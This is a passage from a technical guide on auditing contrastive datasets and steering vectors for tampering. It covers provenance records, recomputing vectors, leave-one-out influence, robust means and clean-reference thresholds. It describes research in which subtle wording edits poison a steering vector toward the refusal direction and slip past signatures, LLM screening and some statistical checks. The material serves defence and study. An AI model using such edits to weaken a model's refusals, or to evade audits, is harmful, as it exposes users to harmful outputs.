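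The US National Security Agency's summary of its *AI Data Security* (2025), which covers data used to train and operate AI systems, recommends signing trusted revisions, tracking where data came from and using trusted infrastructure. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* adds checking integrity during storage and transport. All of this applies to contrastive datasets almost unchanged. A 2026 proposal by Sharif to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, covers signed statements about training data and signatures for model weights, which could be adapted to contrastive pairs and steering vectors. It also covers signatures on each output, but these would do little for a steering file. The proposal is an individual draft and has no official standing.

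### A record for each pair

Signatures cover files, but the damage in a contrastive dataset happens in individual texts. A provenance record states where one pair came from and what has happened to it since. This invented example is for a pair about bullet points:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pair | bullets-012 |
| Text with the trait | "Explain how tides work. Answer in bullet points." |
| Text without the trait | "Explain how tides work." |
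| Source | Line 12 of the team's prompt list, version 4c1d |
| Author or generator | A. Ruiz wrote the prompt; a script, version 77ab, added the instruction |
| Label set by | The same script |
| Created | 3 March 2026 |
| Changes | 9 March 2026: A. Ruiz corrected a spelling mistake; previous hash 02fc… |
| Current hash of both texts | b51e… |
| Reviewed by | J. Okafor, 10 March 2026 |

If a language model wrote the texts, the record should include the model's name and version, the prompt, and the sampling settings. The entry for the label should be on its own line because a faulty script can swap hundreds of labels at once, and the auditor then needs to find every pair the script processed.

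Someone who tampered with a pair could also write a false record for it. Records are still useful because an auditor can check them. Here, the auditor can ask A. Ruiz about the correction, confirm the hashes, and look up line 12 in the original list.

The last of these checks can cover the whole dataset. A comparison program lists every line that differs between the supplied pairs and the upstream version, the earlier dataset they were copied from. The program should match pairs by identifier, so that one deleted pair does not make all the later ones look different, and it should compare labels as well as texts. Each difference should have a recorded explanation.

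If the upstream version is older than the tampering, this comparison exposes all four kinds described in the previous section, including small wording edits. Because it shows only what changed, it misses errors that were already in the upstream version.

### Recomputing the vector

The auditor next runs the supplied texts through the model, recomputes the steering vector and compares the result with the file. A match shows that the vector came from these texts with these settings, but not whether the texts are sound.

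The settings have to be exactly right. Aidakhmetov and colleagues, for instance, used layer 14 in Gemma and layer 18 in Llama, and ran the models in bfloat16, a compact number format. They took the activation at the last token after applying the model's chat template (the standard markers around a user's message). Rotalabs' metadata lists the behaviour, layer, model and extraction method, but not the token position, number format or software version.

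Software can also change the calculation without the user noticing. Lee's library adds standard endings to the texts unless the user supplies others or turns them off, so the model may process more text than the dataset contains. An update in July 2025 fixed an error in the library's extraction code, and another a month later changed its default method. An untampered vector from early 2025 may therefore not match one from the current version. llama.cpp's *cvector-generator* uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, unless the user asks for the mean. Its examples run on a compressed copy of a Llama model, which can give slightly different activations from the full model.

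Even with identical settings, two computers may not produce identical numbers, because they can add the same values in a different order and round differently. The auditor needs a measure of the gap that reflects both direction and length. If $v_{\text{file}}$ is the vector in the file and $v_{\text{new}}$ the recomputed one, a suitable measure is

$$\delta = \frac{\|v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{file}}\|}{\|v_{\text{file}}\|}$$

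Cosine similarity alone would not show that someone had doubled a vector's length. If the publisher rescaled the vector to length one, the auditor should do the same before comparing.

There appears to be no published tolerance for $\delta$, and a single figure would not suit every vector. Rounding to bfloat16 changes a number by up to about 0.4%, which can matter because a steering vector is a small difference between large activations. If the activations have length 100 and the vector has length 4, rounding could move one activation by up to 0.4, or 10% of the vector's length. Averaging over many pairs cancels most of this error because it varies from text to text, so small datasets need a wider tolerance than large ones.

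The auditor can set the tolerance by computing the vector from the same texts on two machines, or in two number formats if the publisher's format is unknown, and choosing a value slightly larger than the $\delta$ between the two results. On the same machine with the same software, the match should be exact or nearly exact. With different hardware, 5% is a reasonable upper limit for the tolerance, since a gap of that size can change the vector's cosine with any other direction by only about 0.05.

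Harmful substitutions are usually much larger than this. In Aidakhmetov and colleagues' lower-case dataset for Llama, the clean vector had a cosine of about −0.01 with the refusal direction, and the altered vector had a cosine of about −0.48. The two vectors are therefore at least 28 degrees apart, so if somebody had shipped the altered vector with the clean texts, $\delta$ would have been at least 0.47.

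A mismatch above the tolerance may come from different settings or software rather than tampering, so the auditor should first ask for the missing settings and try the software version that was current when the publisher made the vector. If the gap remains, the recomputed vector is the better one to use because its origin is known. It is arguably better even when the two match, because the user then doesn't need to load the downloaded file again.

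### When every check passes

Suppose a publisher releases a signed bundle for bullet-point answers. Its three pairs have differences of (5, −2), (3, −4) and (4, −3), as in the worked example where every pair had moved a little. The publisher, or someone with access to its files, edited the wording of the pairs before the first release.

Each file matches its hash, and the signature belongs to the publisher's known account. Every pair has a complete record with a named author. The publisher wrote the prompts for this project, so there is no upstream version to compare them with. The auditor recomputes the vector and gets (4, −3), the same as in the file, and $\delta$ is zero.

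All the checks pass, even though the vector has a cosine of −0.6 with the refusal direction. The data was edited before it was first hashed, so the hashes and signature match the edited version, and recomputing the vector from it gives the same result. Aidakhmetov and colleagues assumed the same conditions for their lightly edited datasets.

With an older copy of the prompts, auditors could compare it line by line with the released version and find every edited word. That copy could be a public dataset the publisher took the prompts from, or drafts the team saved. Auditors should therefore ask for the drafts and the editing history as well as the released version. If nobody has kept them, auditors can only examine the released texts.

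## Screening the pairs

If no earlier version of a dataset survives, the auditor has to look for tampering in the released pairs. Reading the texts can reveal swapped labels and pairs about the wrong behaviour. Running the texts through the model and examining the difference in activations for each pair can reveal a minority of bad pairs in a dataset that is too large to read. Small wording edits across the whole dataset are much harder to find with either method.

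### Labels and unrelated differences

A label is wrong if the text marked as showing the trait doesn't show it, or if its partner does. For traits such as bold text or lower case, a short script can check every pair. For traits such as sycophancy, somebody has to read the texts, or a sample of them if the dataset is large. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, a random sample of $n$ pairs contains at least one wrong label with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If 10% of the labels are swapped, a sample of 30 pairs has a 96% chance of containing a swapped one. If 2% are swapped, the chance is only 45%, and reaching 95% takes about 150 pairs. Rare swaps matter less, because swapping 2% of the labels shortens the vector by only about 4%.

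The auditor should next check whether the two texts in each pair differ in anything besides the trait. In multiple-choice pairs, the auditor should count how often each answer letter goes with the trait, since Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that models were easier to steer towards the trait when its answer had a particular letter or position. The preferred letter was B in a corrigibility dataset and A in a self-awareness dataset. Such factors explained much of the variation in steering in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. Balancing the letters helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, since Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that models favoured certain answers even when the training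 data was balanced.

A similar fault can arise when developers build pairs from a model's own successes and failures. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradiction items, success nearly always meant answering "contradiction" and failure meant answering "entailment", so the difference between the two groups mostly captured a preference for one label. A vector computed by principal component analysis had the same fault, and steering with it cut accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%. The paper's proposed remedies include balancing successes and failures within each class and swapping the labels in the question template.

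Length is easy to check by counting tokens. If length is unrelated to the trait, the text with the trait should be longer in about half the pairs. In 20 pairs, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 happens by chance only about 4% of the time. Some designs guarantee a difference in length. Aidakhmetov and colleagues made each text with the trait by adding an instruction to a prompt, so it was always longer than its partner. Adding a neutral instruction of similar length to the other text would remove that difference.

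To check for topic skew, the auditor should first see whether the two texts in each pair share a prompt, because a shared prompt cancels most of the skew that Xenos and colleagues measured. If they don't, the auditor should sort both sets of texts by topic and compare the counts.

### Comparing wording without the originals

A line-by-line comparison with the original texts, if they exist, shows every edit. Without them, a reviewer can sometimes compare the two texts in each pair with each other. In Aidakhmetov and colleagues' clean datasets, the two texts were identical apart from the added instruction. Their method then edited each text separately, so the two copies of a prompt would usually no longer match. A program that removes the instruction and compares the remaining text should therefore list most of the changes.

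This comparison follows from the design of the pairs, but Aidakhmetov and colleagues did not test it as a defence. It is also of little use for detecting tampering when the trait runs through a whole answer, as politeness does, because the two texts then differ almost everywhere.

Reading the pairs is not enough to detect tampering reliably. Typical substitutions were "describe" for "write", "message" for "letter" and "concise" for "short", which nobody seeing the prompt for the first time would question. A few were odder, such as "receipt" for "recipe" or "China" for "Japan". The instruction naming the trait was unchanged, so a reviewer who checked only that instruction would have found nothing wrong.

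### Screening with a language model

A language model can read every text in a dataset at little cost. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag any text that was harmful, unethical, similar to a jailbreak or apparently doctored. They first tested the screen on 128 prompts known to be harmful and 128 known to be harmless. It flagged all of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones.

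The screen flagged none of the 320 clean pair texts and only 17 of the 960 altered ones, or 1.8%. Eleven of the 17 were versions of a single request to explain to a 10-year-old how a refrigerator works. The edits had replaced "refrigerator" with words such as "bartender", which looked suspicious next to a child's age. Three more came from a prompt about eating, in which the edits had replaced the food with a person. The model flagged accidental word combinations that looked suspicious, and most of the edits produced none.

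The 960 texts came from 24 altered datasets, so at least seven of those datasets received no flag. A flag is still worth following up, since no clean text received one. But a dataset without flags may still have been altered, because the screen missed most altered texts. Aidakhmetov and colleagues do not regard the screen as a security barrier, partly because whoever edits a dataset can also run the screen on it.

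The weakness is that the model judged each text separately. Each altered text is harmless by itself, and the harm appears only when the software averages the differences between texts. At least for pairs that share a prompt, it would be better to show the model both texts and ask it to list every difference unrelated to the trait. The accuracy of this screen would need testing on clean and altered pairs before anybody relied on it.

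### Pair differences and leave-one-out vectors

The auditor next runs the texts through the model and computes each pair difference $d_k$. The cosine similarity between $d_k$ and the steering vector $v$ measures how consistent that pair is with the dataset as a whole. A swapped pair tends to have a negative cosine, while a pair of random texts tends to have one near zero.

In small datasets this cosine is flattering, because each difference is part of the mean. If 20 differences had equal lengths and were all at right angles to one another, each would still have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$ with their mean. The solution is to compute the vector again without the pair in question:

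$$v_{-k} = \frac{N v - d_k}{N-1}, \qquad v - v_{-k} = \frac{d_k - v}{N-1}$$

The first formula gives the leave-one-out vector without running the model again. The second gives the shift that pair $k$ caused in the steering vector. Dividing the length of that shift by $\|v\|$ gives the pair's influence as a share of the vector's length.

The two altered datasets in the worked example both have the steering vector (4, −3), which has a cosine of −0.6 with the refusal direction.

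| Dataset | Pair difference | Cosine with the mean | Influence | Cosine of $v_{-k}$ with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad pair | (5, 1) | 0.67 | 0.41 | −0.82 |
| One bad pair | (3, −1) | 0.95 | 0.22 | −0.66 |
| One bad pair | (4, −9) | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Every pair moved a little | (5, −2) | 0.97 | 0.14 | −0.71 |
| Every pair moved a little | (3, −4) | 0.96 | 0.14 | −0.49 |
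| Every pair moved a little | (4, −3) | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.60 |

In the first dataset, the bad pair has a higher cosine with the mean than the honest pair (5, 1) does, because the bad pair has pulled the mean towards itself. An auditor who ranked the pairs only by this cosine would have suspected the honest pair. Measuring each pair's influence identifies the bad one, since leaving it out removes the whole refusal component from the mean.

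In the second dataset, no pair stands out. The influences are slightly lower than in the clean dataset, where the largest is 0.18, and the refusal component remains no matter which pair the auditor leaves out.

Leaving out single pairs also becomes less useful as the dataset grows. With 800 pairs, even a pair difference ten times as long as the steering vector moves it by at most 1.4% of its length. The auditor should then leave out whole groups, such as all the pairs from one author, script or upload date. For a group $G$ of pairs, the vector without them is

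$$v_{-G} = \frac{N v - \sum_{k \in G} d_k}{N - |G|}$$

One practical reason to record the provenance of each pair is that auditors can then recompute the vector with one source left out. If a single source supplied a batch of pairs about another behaviour, leaving out that source noticeably changes the vector's direction, while leaving out any one of the pairs hardly changes it.

Where there are no records, the cosines between pair differences can help identify injected pairs. The differences from injected pairs may be more similar to one another than to the rest, and so form a separate group. The pairs in such a group are worth reading, but the group isn't proof of tampering, since a clean dataset may cover two sides of a trait.

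### How much agreement to expect

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, provide good evidence against rejecting a dataset just because its pair differences disagree with one another. They built vectors for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using 250 multiple-choice pairs for each, and nobody had tampered with the datasets. The pair differences agreed closely with their mean in the six datasets that steered best, but were widely scattered in the six that steered worst, with some at right angles to the mean.

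Low agreement predicted weaker steering and more cases of steering in the wrong direction. Across all the datasets, steering moved the model's answers away from the trait on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% in individual datasets. Low agreement, whatever its cause, is therefore a good reason to doubt that a vector will work, but it is weak evidence of tampering.

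Agreement also depends on the format of the pairs. Braun's thesis, which extends the same research, compares seven formats and finds that adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts made the pair differences agree much more closely. In the formats that used instructions without supplying an answer, vectors built from ten pairs were very close to the vector built from the full dataset. An auditor should therefore compare a dataset's agreement only with other datasets in the same format. Scattered differences, which are unremarkable in multiple-choice data, are more surprising when each text with the trait contains an explicit instruction.

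Two averages are in use, and they give very different numbers. One is the average cosine between pairs of differences, here $\bar{c}$, and the other is the average cosine between each difference and the mean. If all the differences have the same length,

$$\text{average cosine with the mean} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\bar{c}}$$

With 250 pairs, an average cosine similarity of 0.10 between the pairs' difference vectors corresponds to an average of 0.32 between each difference vector and their mean, so an auditor has to know which of the two averages a publisher has reported.

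The lengths of the pair differences are more consistent across datasets. Braun divided each length by its dataset's average and found roughly bell-shaped distributions with similar spreads, whether or not the dataset's vector steered well. A difference several times longer than the average is therefore unusual in any of these datasets, and the pair's texts are worth inspecting.

Agreement among the pair differences depends on how the texts are paired, but the steering vector does not. If somebody sorts only one column of the file, the pair differences scatter while the vector stays the same. The auditor should rule this out before drawing conclusions from low agreement.

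### The Lee–Valiant robust mean

A developer can replace the ordinary mean with a robust one instead of searching for bad pairs. The version that worked best on steering data is a three-step method from *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions* (Lee and Valiant, 2022).

1. Estimate a rough centre $\kappa$ from part of the data. The software divides these points into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages separately for each coordinate.
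2. Set aside the $t$ points that lie farthest from $\kappa$, along with the points used in the first step.
3. Add up the offsets of the remaining points from $\kappa$, divide by the total number of points $n$, and add the result to $\kappa$:

$$\hat{\mu} = \kappa + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in K} (x_i - \kappa)$$

Here $K$ is the set of remaining points. Suppose nine of ten points are at (4, 0) and one bad point is at (4, −30). Their ordinary mean is (4, −3). If the rough centre is the median of five of these points, each in its own block, it is (4, 0) even when the bad point is among the five. Setting aside the point farthest from this centre removes the bad one, so the robust mean is (4, 0).

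Lee and Valiant prove that the method is nearly optimal when all the points are drawn independently from one distribution, which may produce extreme values. The theorem does not cover planted points. It also requires far more data than steering datasets contain. Even at its loosest settings, it requires about 28 billion points, and its formula for $t$ would mean discarding 3.7 million of them. The support for using the method against tampering therefore comes from experiments.

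In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) replaced these constants with practical ones. They compute the centre from half the data in ten blocks, and set $t$ to the expected share of bad points multiplied by $n$. A simplified version averages only the remaining points and did slightly better in their tests. Since $t$ is fixed in advance, the method sets aside some points even in a clean dataset, so exclusion is not evidence against a pair. The result can depend on which half supplies the centre, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with several random splits.

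### What the robust mean repaired

Anderson and colleagues applied the Lee–Valiant mean to their corrupted datasets. When random text replaced up to 30% of the pairs, the resulting vector steered as well as one built from only the good pairs. When labels were swapped, it nearly matched the good-pairs vector except at 40%, mainly because the method restored the vector's length. When the injected pairs showed a behaviour roughly opposite to the intended one, the method restored most of the declared trait and removed most of the injected behaviour. It had almost no effect on clean datasets, so there is little risk in trying it.

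The method was unreliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. It selects points only by their distance from the centre, and the activations for two similar behaviours overlap, so it discards some genuine points that lie farther out than the injected ones. When Anderson and colleagues put power-seeking pairs into a wealth-seeking dataset, the robust vector ended up closer to the power-seeking direction than the ordinary mean was. In other combinations of similar behaviours, the method often weakened the intended behaviour slightly further, though it usually reduced the injected behaviour as well.

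With about ten times as many pairs, the Lee–Valiant mean still repaired only part of the damage from swapped labels and injected pairs.

Three other robust methods mostly gave nearly the same result as the ordinary mean. The reasons differ.

Median of means, which supplies the rough centre above, can be used on the whole dataset. It works when the bad points fall into a minority of the blocks. If 20% of 800 pairs are bad and the pairs are split at random into ten blocks, each block gets about 16 bad pairs. All the block averages then shift by about the same amount, and so does their median.

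Coordinate pruning drops the highest and lowest values in each coordinate before averaging. A shift in a steering vector is usually spread over thousands of coordinates. If a point's total distance of ten standard deviations is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, the point is off by only 0.16 standard deviations in each, so pruning drops hardly any of its values.

Quantum entropy scoring looks for directions in which the data vary more than they should, removes the most extreme points along them, and repeats. On the steering data, it often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues suspect this is because the activations do not follow the normal distribution the method assumes, and because they have more coordinates than there are pairs. With so few points, even clean data vary a lot in some direction by chance, so the method needs a high threshold for removing points. Under the threshold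 that Anderson and Phillips derive, 800 points with 4,096 coordinates would need about 13 times the expected variance in some direction before the method removed any.

The ranking was quite different on artificial data. In most of Anderson and Phillips' tests, quantum entropy scoring with the corrected threshold gave an estimate close to the mean of the good points. The simplified Lee–Valiant method did considerably worse when the bad points formed a tight cluster at an ordinary distance from the centre, where distance alone cannot identify them. Results on artificial data are therefore a poor guide to how well a method will protect a steering vector, and even success on one set of steering data may not carry over to another.

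With a robust mean, unlike an ordinary mean, the result can depend on whether we average or subtract first. Anderson and colleagues usually got better repairs by computing a robust mean for each group of texts and then subtracting than by taking a robust mean of the pair differences. Pair differences are still better for deciding which pairs to read.

An auditor can screen the pairs by comparing the robust mean with the ordinary mean. If the two vectors differ clearly in direction or length, a minority of texts is probably shifting the ordinary mean, and the auditor should read the most influential pairs first. If they agree, the auditor has learned only that no minority of texts lies far from the rest.

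### Shifts that every pair shares

Leave-one-out vectors and robust means both compare some of the pairs with the rest, so they can miss an edit that shifts the differences of nearly all the pairs slightly in the same direction. The rough centre moves with the pairs, each leave-one-out vector keeps the shift, and agreement between the pairs may even rise because their differences now share that shift.

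The shift can still be visible in the average. Suppose the auditor suspects a particular direction, such as the refusal direction $r$. The signed length of each pair difference along it is

$$s_k = \frac{d_k \cdot r}{\|r\|}$$

In clean data these values vary from pair to pair, with mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the edits lower every value by $\sigma/2$, no single pair looks odd, because about 31% of clean pairs lie at least that far below the mean.

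The average of $N$ values varies much less than one value does. Its standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so the auditor can measure the shift in standard errors:

$$z = \frac{\bar{s} - m_0}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}}$$

With 20 pairs, a drop of half a standard deviation gives $z = -0.5\sqrt{20} \approx -2.2$. Clean data would produce a drop this large by chance 1 to 2% of the time. With 100 pairs, the same drop would be 5 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

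The auditor has to choose the direction before looking at the data. Activations have thousands of coordinates, so there are many directions to try, and testing 100 unrelated ones at this level would produce about one false alarm on clean data. Refusal is an obvious choice because the known wording edits targeted it. The screen would miss a shift along a direction that nobody thought to test.

In a large dataset, the size of the shift matters as well as the number of standard errors. With 800 pairs, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is 2.8 standard errors, and a harmless change in prompt style might cause a shift of that size.

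The test also needs a trusted set of clean baseline pairs to estimate $m_0$ and $\sigma$. Setting $m_0$ to zero is not safe, because some traits naturally lie partly along the refusal direction. The baseline pairs should show the same trait in the same format as the pairs being screened, and the auditor should run them through the same model at the same layer.

A small baseline weakens the result because its mean is uncertain. With $M$ trusted pairs in the baseline, the standard error becomes $\sigma\sqrt{1/N + 1/M}$. Comparing 20 suspect pairs with 20 trusted ones reduces the shift in the example from 2.2 to 1.6 standard errors, which is too small to be convincing. With 200 trusted pairs, the shift is 2.1 standard errors. An auditor with no trusted pairs cannot tell whether a component along the refusal direction comes from the edits or from the trait.

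## Comparing the vector with a clean reference

An auditor can also use trusted pairs to compute a clean reference vector and compare the suspect vector with it. The auditor doesn't need to guess what the tampering was meant to achieve, and can make the comparison even if the publisher has released only the vector. But honest vectors for the same trait also differ in direction, sometimes by more than a harmful set of edits would rotate them.

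### Where a reference can come from

The easiest reference to obtain is an earlier version of the same dataset or vector, saved before the suspected tampering. It takes almost no work to get if somebody kept it, but the auditor has to confirm its date and origin. The auditor can also use the unedited source texts, such as a public prompt list that the publisher drew on, but this takes a little more work because the auditor has to repeat the publisher's processing.

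The suspect vector and the reference vector are built from the same prompts, so any peculiarity in the choice of prompts affects both equally. Their cosine similarity should therefore be close to 1, and even a modest difference in direction needs an explanation.

If neither exists, somebody has to write new pairs. Templates can reduce the work. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered models to mention a hint from the prompt while reasoning about a question. They built one vector from the model's own answers, labelled by another model, and one from templated answers that did or did not mention the hint. In a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, the two vectors had nearly the same average effect on how often the model mentioned the hint. Their cosine similarity was 0.80, so they were about 37 degrees apart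 without any tampering.

Having an independent team write the reference pairs is the most expensive option, but it protects against tampering inside the auditor's organisation and against the habits of a single author. The team should receive the trait definition and the required format, but not the suspect pairs. Two teams that use the same language model to write their pairs are less independent than they appear.

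### Matching the recipe

The reference has to use the same model, layer, token position, prompt format and formula as the suspect vector. One reason is that source text and token position can double a vector's success rate, as Ye and colleagues found. The effect on its direction can be even larger.

Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the final answer. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. The highest cosines (0.61 to 0.86) were between three formats that supplied the answer along with an instruction, examples or both. Yet the formats steered about equally well on average. A publisher who changed the format between releases could therefore produce a vector almost at right angles to the old one, so a low cosine alone does not show tampering.

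These vectors perform similarly on average, but they are not interchangeable. In Braun's thesis, vectors from different formats often worked well on different questions, and for some formats their performance was negatively correlated across questions.

The formula used to compute the reference vector matters as much as the format. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) computed two vectors from the same 50 pairs, one by averaging the pair differences and the other by principal component analysis. Across five traits and two models, the cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, although both led to similar trait scores. The negative values may mean little, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The scores could also be similar because neither vector had much effect at the strength used. Even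 so, an auditor shouldn't compare a mean difference with a principal component, which llama.cpp's generator computes by default.

Other formulas can produce much more similar vectors. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares mean-difference vectors with vectors from logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates the two groups of texts. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.94 to 0.99 for three combinations of model and trait, but only 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model.

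A difference in layers can also cause a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer separately for each dataset, and one dataset's vector came from an early layer. That vector did not align with the vectors from the other datasets, although it still worked on those datasets' questions.

If the publisher supplies the pairs, the auditor can first confirm that the suspect file matches them, then compute both vectors with the same recipe. That avoids most of these problems, but differences in prompt format remain because the format is part of the texts.

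### How closely honest vectors agree

Braun's thesis measures how quickly a steering vector converges as the dataset grows. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun computed a benchmark vector from 500 multiple-choice pairs. He drew 25 random subsets of each size, from 15 to 150 pairs, and compared each subset's vector with the benchmark. For most behaviours, the average cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

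These figures are too optimistic for an audit because every subset came from the same 500 pairs as the benchmark. An auditor usually compares two datasets with no pairs in common, and the reference dataset may be no larger than the suspect one.

The expected cosine between two independent vectors follows from a short calculation. Let $\mu$ be the mean pair difference that an unlimited supply of honest pairs would give, and $m$ its length. Let $T$ be the total variance, the average squared distance of a pair difference from $\mu$. Two honest teams each write $n$ pairs and obtain the vectors

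$$v_A = \mu + e_A, \qquad v_B = \mu + e_B$$

The errors $e_A$ and $e_B$ are independent and average to zero, and each has an expected squared length of $T/n$. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, confirmed this rate of decline in experiments on closely related vectors, using image, text and tabular data: doubling the number of randomly drawn examples roughly halves the variance. Since the errors are unrelated to each other and to $\mu$,

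$$\mathbb{E}[v_A \cdot v_B] = m^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|v_A\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|v_B\|^2 = m^2 + \frac{T}{n}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives the approximate cosine:

$$\cos(v_A, v_B) \approx \frac{m^2}{m^2 + T/n} = \frac{1}{1 + T/(n\,m^2)}$$

The result depends only on the number of pairs and on $T/m^2$, which measures how scattered the pair differences are relative to their mean. In Braun's data, a typical pair difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets that steered best, and more than four times as long in those that steered worst. The squared length of a pair difference averages $m^2 + T$, so these ratios correspond to $T/m^2$ values of about 3 and above 15.

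The table applies the formula to three levels of scatter. Random errors add length, so an untampered vector tends to be longer than $m$, and the last column shows by how much at the highest level of scatter.

| Pairs in each dataset | Cosine, $T/m^2 = 1$ | Cosine, $T/m^2 = 3$ | Cosine, $T/m^2 = 20$ | Length relative to $m$, $T/m^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
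| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| 800 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

With scattered differences, two honest vectors from 20 pairs each are typically 60 degrees apart. A larger reference helps only partly. If the datasets have $n_A$ and $n_B$ pairs, the expected cosine is

$$\cos(v_A, v_B) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \dfrac{T}{n_A m^2}\right)\left(1 + \dfrac{T}{n_B m^2}\right)}}$$

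At $T/m^2 = 20$, a suspect with 20 pairs has an expected cosine of at most 0.71, however many pairs the reference contains.

The same reasoning corrects for the overlap in Braun's subsets. For a subset of $n$ pairs and a benchmark of $M$ pairs that includes it, the expected cosine is about $\sqrt{(1 + T/(Mm^2))/(1 + T/(nm^2))}$. A behaviour that only just reached 0.95 with 150 pairs would have $T/m^2$ of about 24, and two independent vectors from 150 pairs each would then have a cosine of about 0.86. For a behaviour that only just reached 0.9 with 100 pairs, two independent vectors from 100 pairs each would have a cosine of about 0.76. Most of Braun's behaviours had higher cosines, but an auditor who adopted 0.95 as a pass mark for 150 pairs would still reject many untampered vectors.

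To use the formula, the auditor can estimate both quantities from $N$ trusted pairs with mean $v$:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\|d_k - v\|^2, \qquad \hat{m}^2 = \|v\|^2 - \frac{\hat{T}}{N}$$

The subtraction in the second estimate matters in small datasets. With 20 pairs and $T/m^2 = 20$, random error accounts for half of $\|v\|^2$, and leaving it in would make honest vectors seem to agree much better than they do. If $\hat{m}^2$ is near zero or negative, the pairs are too few or too scattered to provide a reference.

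### Setting the threshold

The formula gives an average, but setting a threshold also requires the spread around it, which the auditor can measure by resampling. Suppose the suspect dataset has 100 pairs and the auditor has 400 trusted ones.

1. Split the trusted pairs at random into groups of 100 and 300, and compute a vector from each. The smaller group stands in for an honest suspect.
2. Record the cosine between the two vectors. Also record the projection of the smaller group's vector onto the reference, divided by the length of the reference.
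3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new splits.
4. Compare the suspect vector with references built from 300 trusted pairs, using the same two measures.

If the auditor is willing to reject 1% of honest vectors, the cosine threshold is the tenth-lowest of the 1,000 values. Testing the projection as well adds a second chance of a false alarm, so each test should have a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to keep the total near 1%. The right rate depends on what follows an alarm. If the auditor only rereads some pairs, 5% may be acceptable, but a site that screened thousands of uploads at that rate would have to investigate hundreds of honest vectors.

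The cosine and the projection detect different faults. Anderson and colleagues found that swapped labels mainly shorten a vector, while pairs for another behaviour also turn it. The projection is a better measure than the plain length when the datasets differ in size. At $T/m^2 = 20$, random error alone would typically make an honest vector from 20 pairs 36% longer than one from 250 pairs. The expected projection doesn't depend on the size of the suspect dataset, because the suspect vector's random errors are unrelated to the direction of an independent reference.

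The 400 trusted pairs contain only four separate groups of 100, so the thousand splits are not independent datasets and a 1% threshold is a rough estimate. The threshold also applies only to the setting where the auditor measured it. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the amount of variation depended on the layer and on how the software computed the vector, although its rate of decline was much the same.

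Resampling one author's pairs also misses the differences between authors. Nguyen and colleagues built vectors for four kinds of hint in the same model, including a professor's opinion and a block of metadata. Three of the four vectors had cosines between 0.49 and 0.82 with one another. They were far more similar than random directions, which had cosines within about 0.02 of zero, but much less similar than vectors from repeated draws of one large dataset would be.

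The formula can allow for this. Suppose each honest source adds its own consistent lean to the mean difference, and these leans are independent, with an average squared length of $B$. The expected cosine becomes

$$\cos(v_A, v_B) \approx \frac{1}{1 + B/m^2 + T/(n\,m^2)}$$

More pairs reduce the last term but leave $B/m^2$ unchanged. If such leans explained the whole gap between Nguyen and colleagues' templated and labelled vectors, $B$ would be a quarter of $m^2$, and no number of pairs would raise the expected cosine above 0.80. The auditor should therefore collect trusted pairs from at least two authors. Each round of resampling can then use one author's pairs in place of the suspect and another's for the reference.

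If the clean reference comes from an earlier version of the same texts, the auditor needs a different threshold. Random splits would set it much too low, because the old and new vectors share their prompts. If the publisher says that the only changes were harmless corrections, the auditor can make a similar number of harmless edits to the old texts, repeat this with different edits, and measure how far each set turns the vector. The suspect vector should not have turned much further from the old one than these edits turn it.

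### How tampering can hide behind a high cosine

The altered lower-case vector that Aidakhmetov and colleagues built for Llama had a cosine of −0.48 with the refusal direction, so its cosine with the clean vector can be at most about 0.88. With this vector, the model carried out more than half of the harmful requests, even though a cosine of 0.88 might look reassuring.

The dataset had 20 pairs. The table shows that two untampered vectors, each built from 20 pairs, would have an average cosine of 0.87 at $T/m^2 = 3$ and 0.50 at $T/m^2 = 20$. A vector that far from its reference would be normal in either case.

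The comparison is harder for an auditor who lacks the original texts and has to build the reference from other pairs. If that reference is at a right angle to the refusal direction, the tampering multiplies the cosine by about 0.88. At $T/m^2 = 20$, the expected cosine would fall from 0.50 to 0.44, a change that ordinary variation could easily hide.

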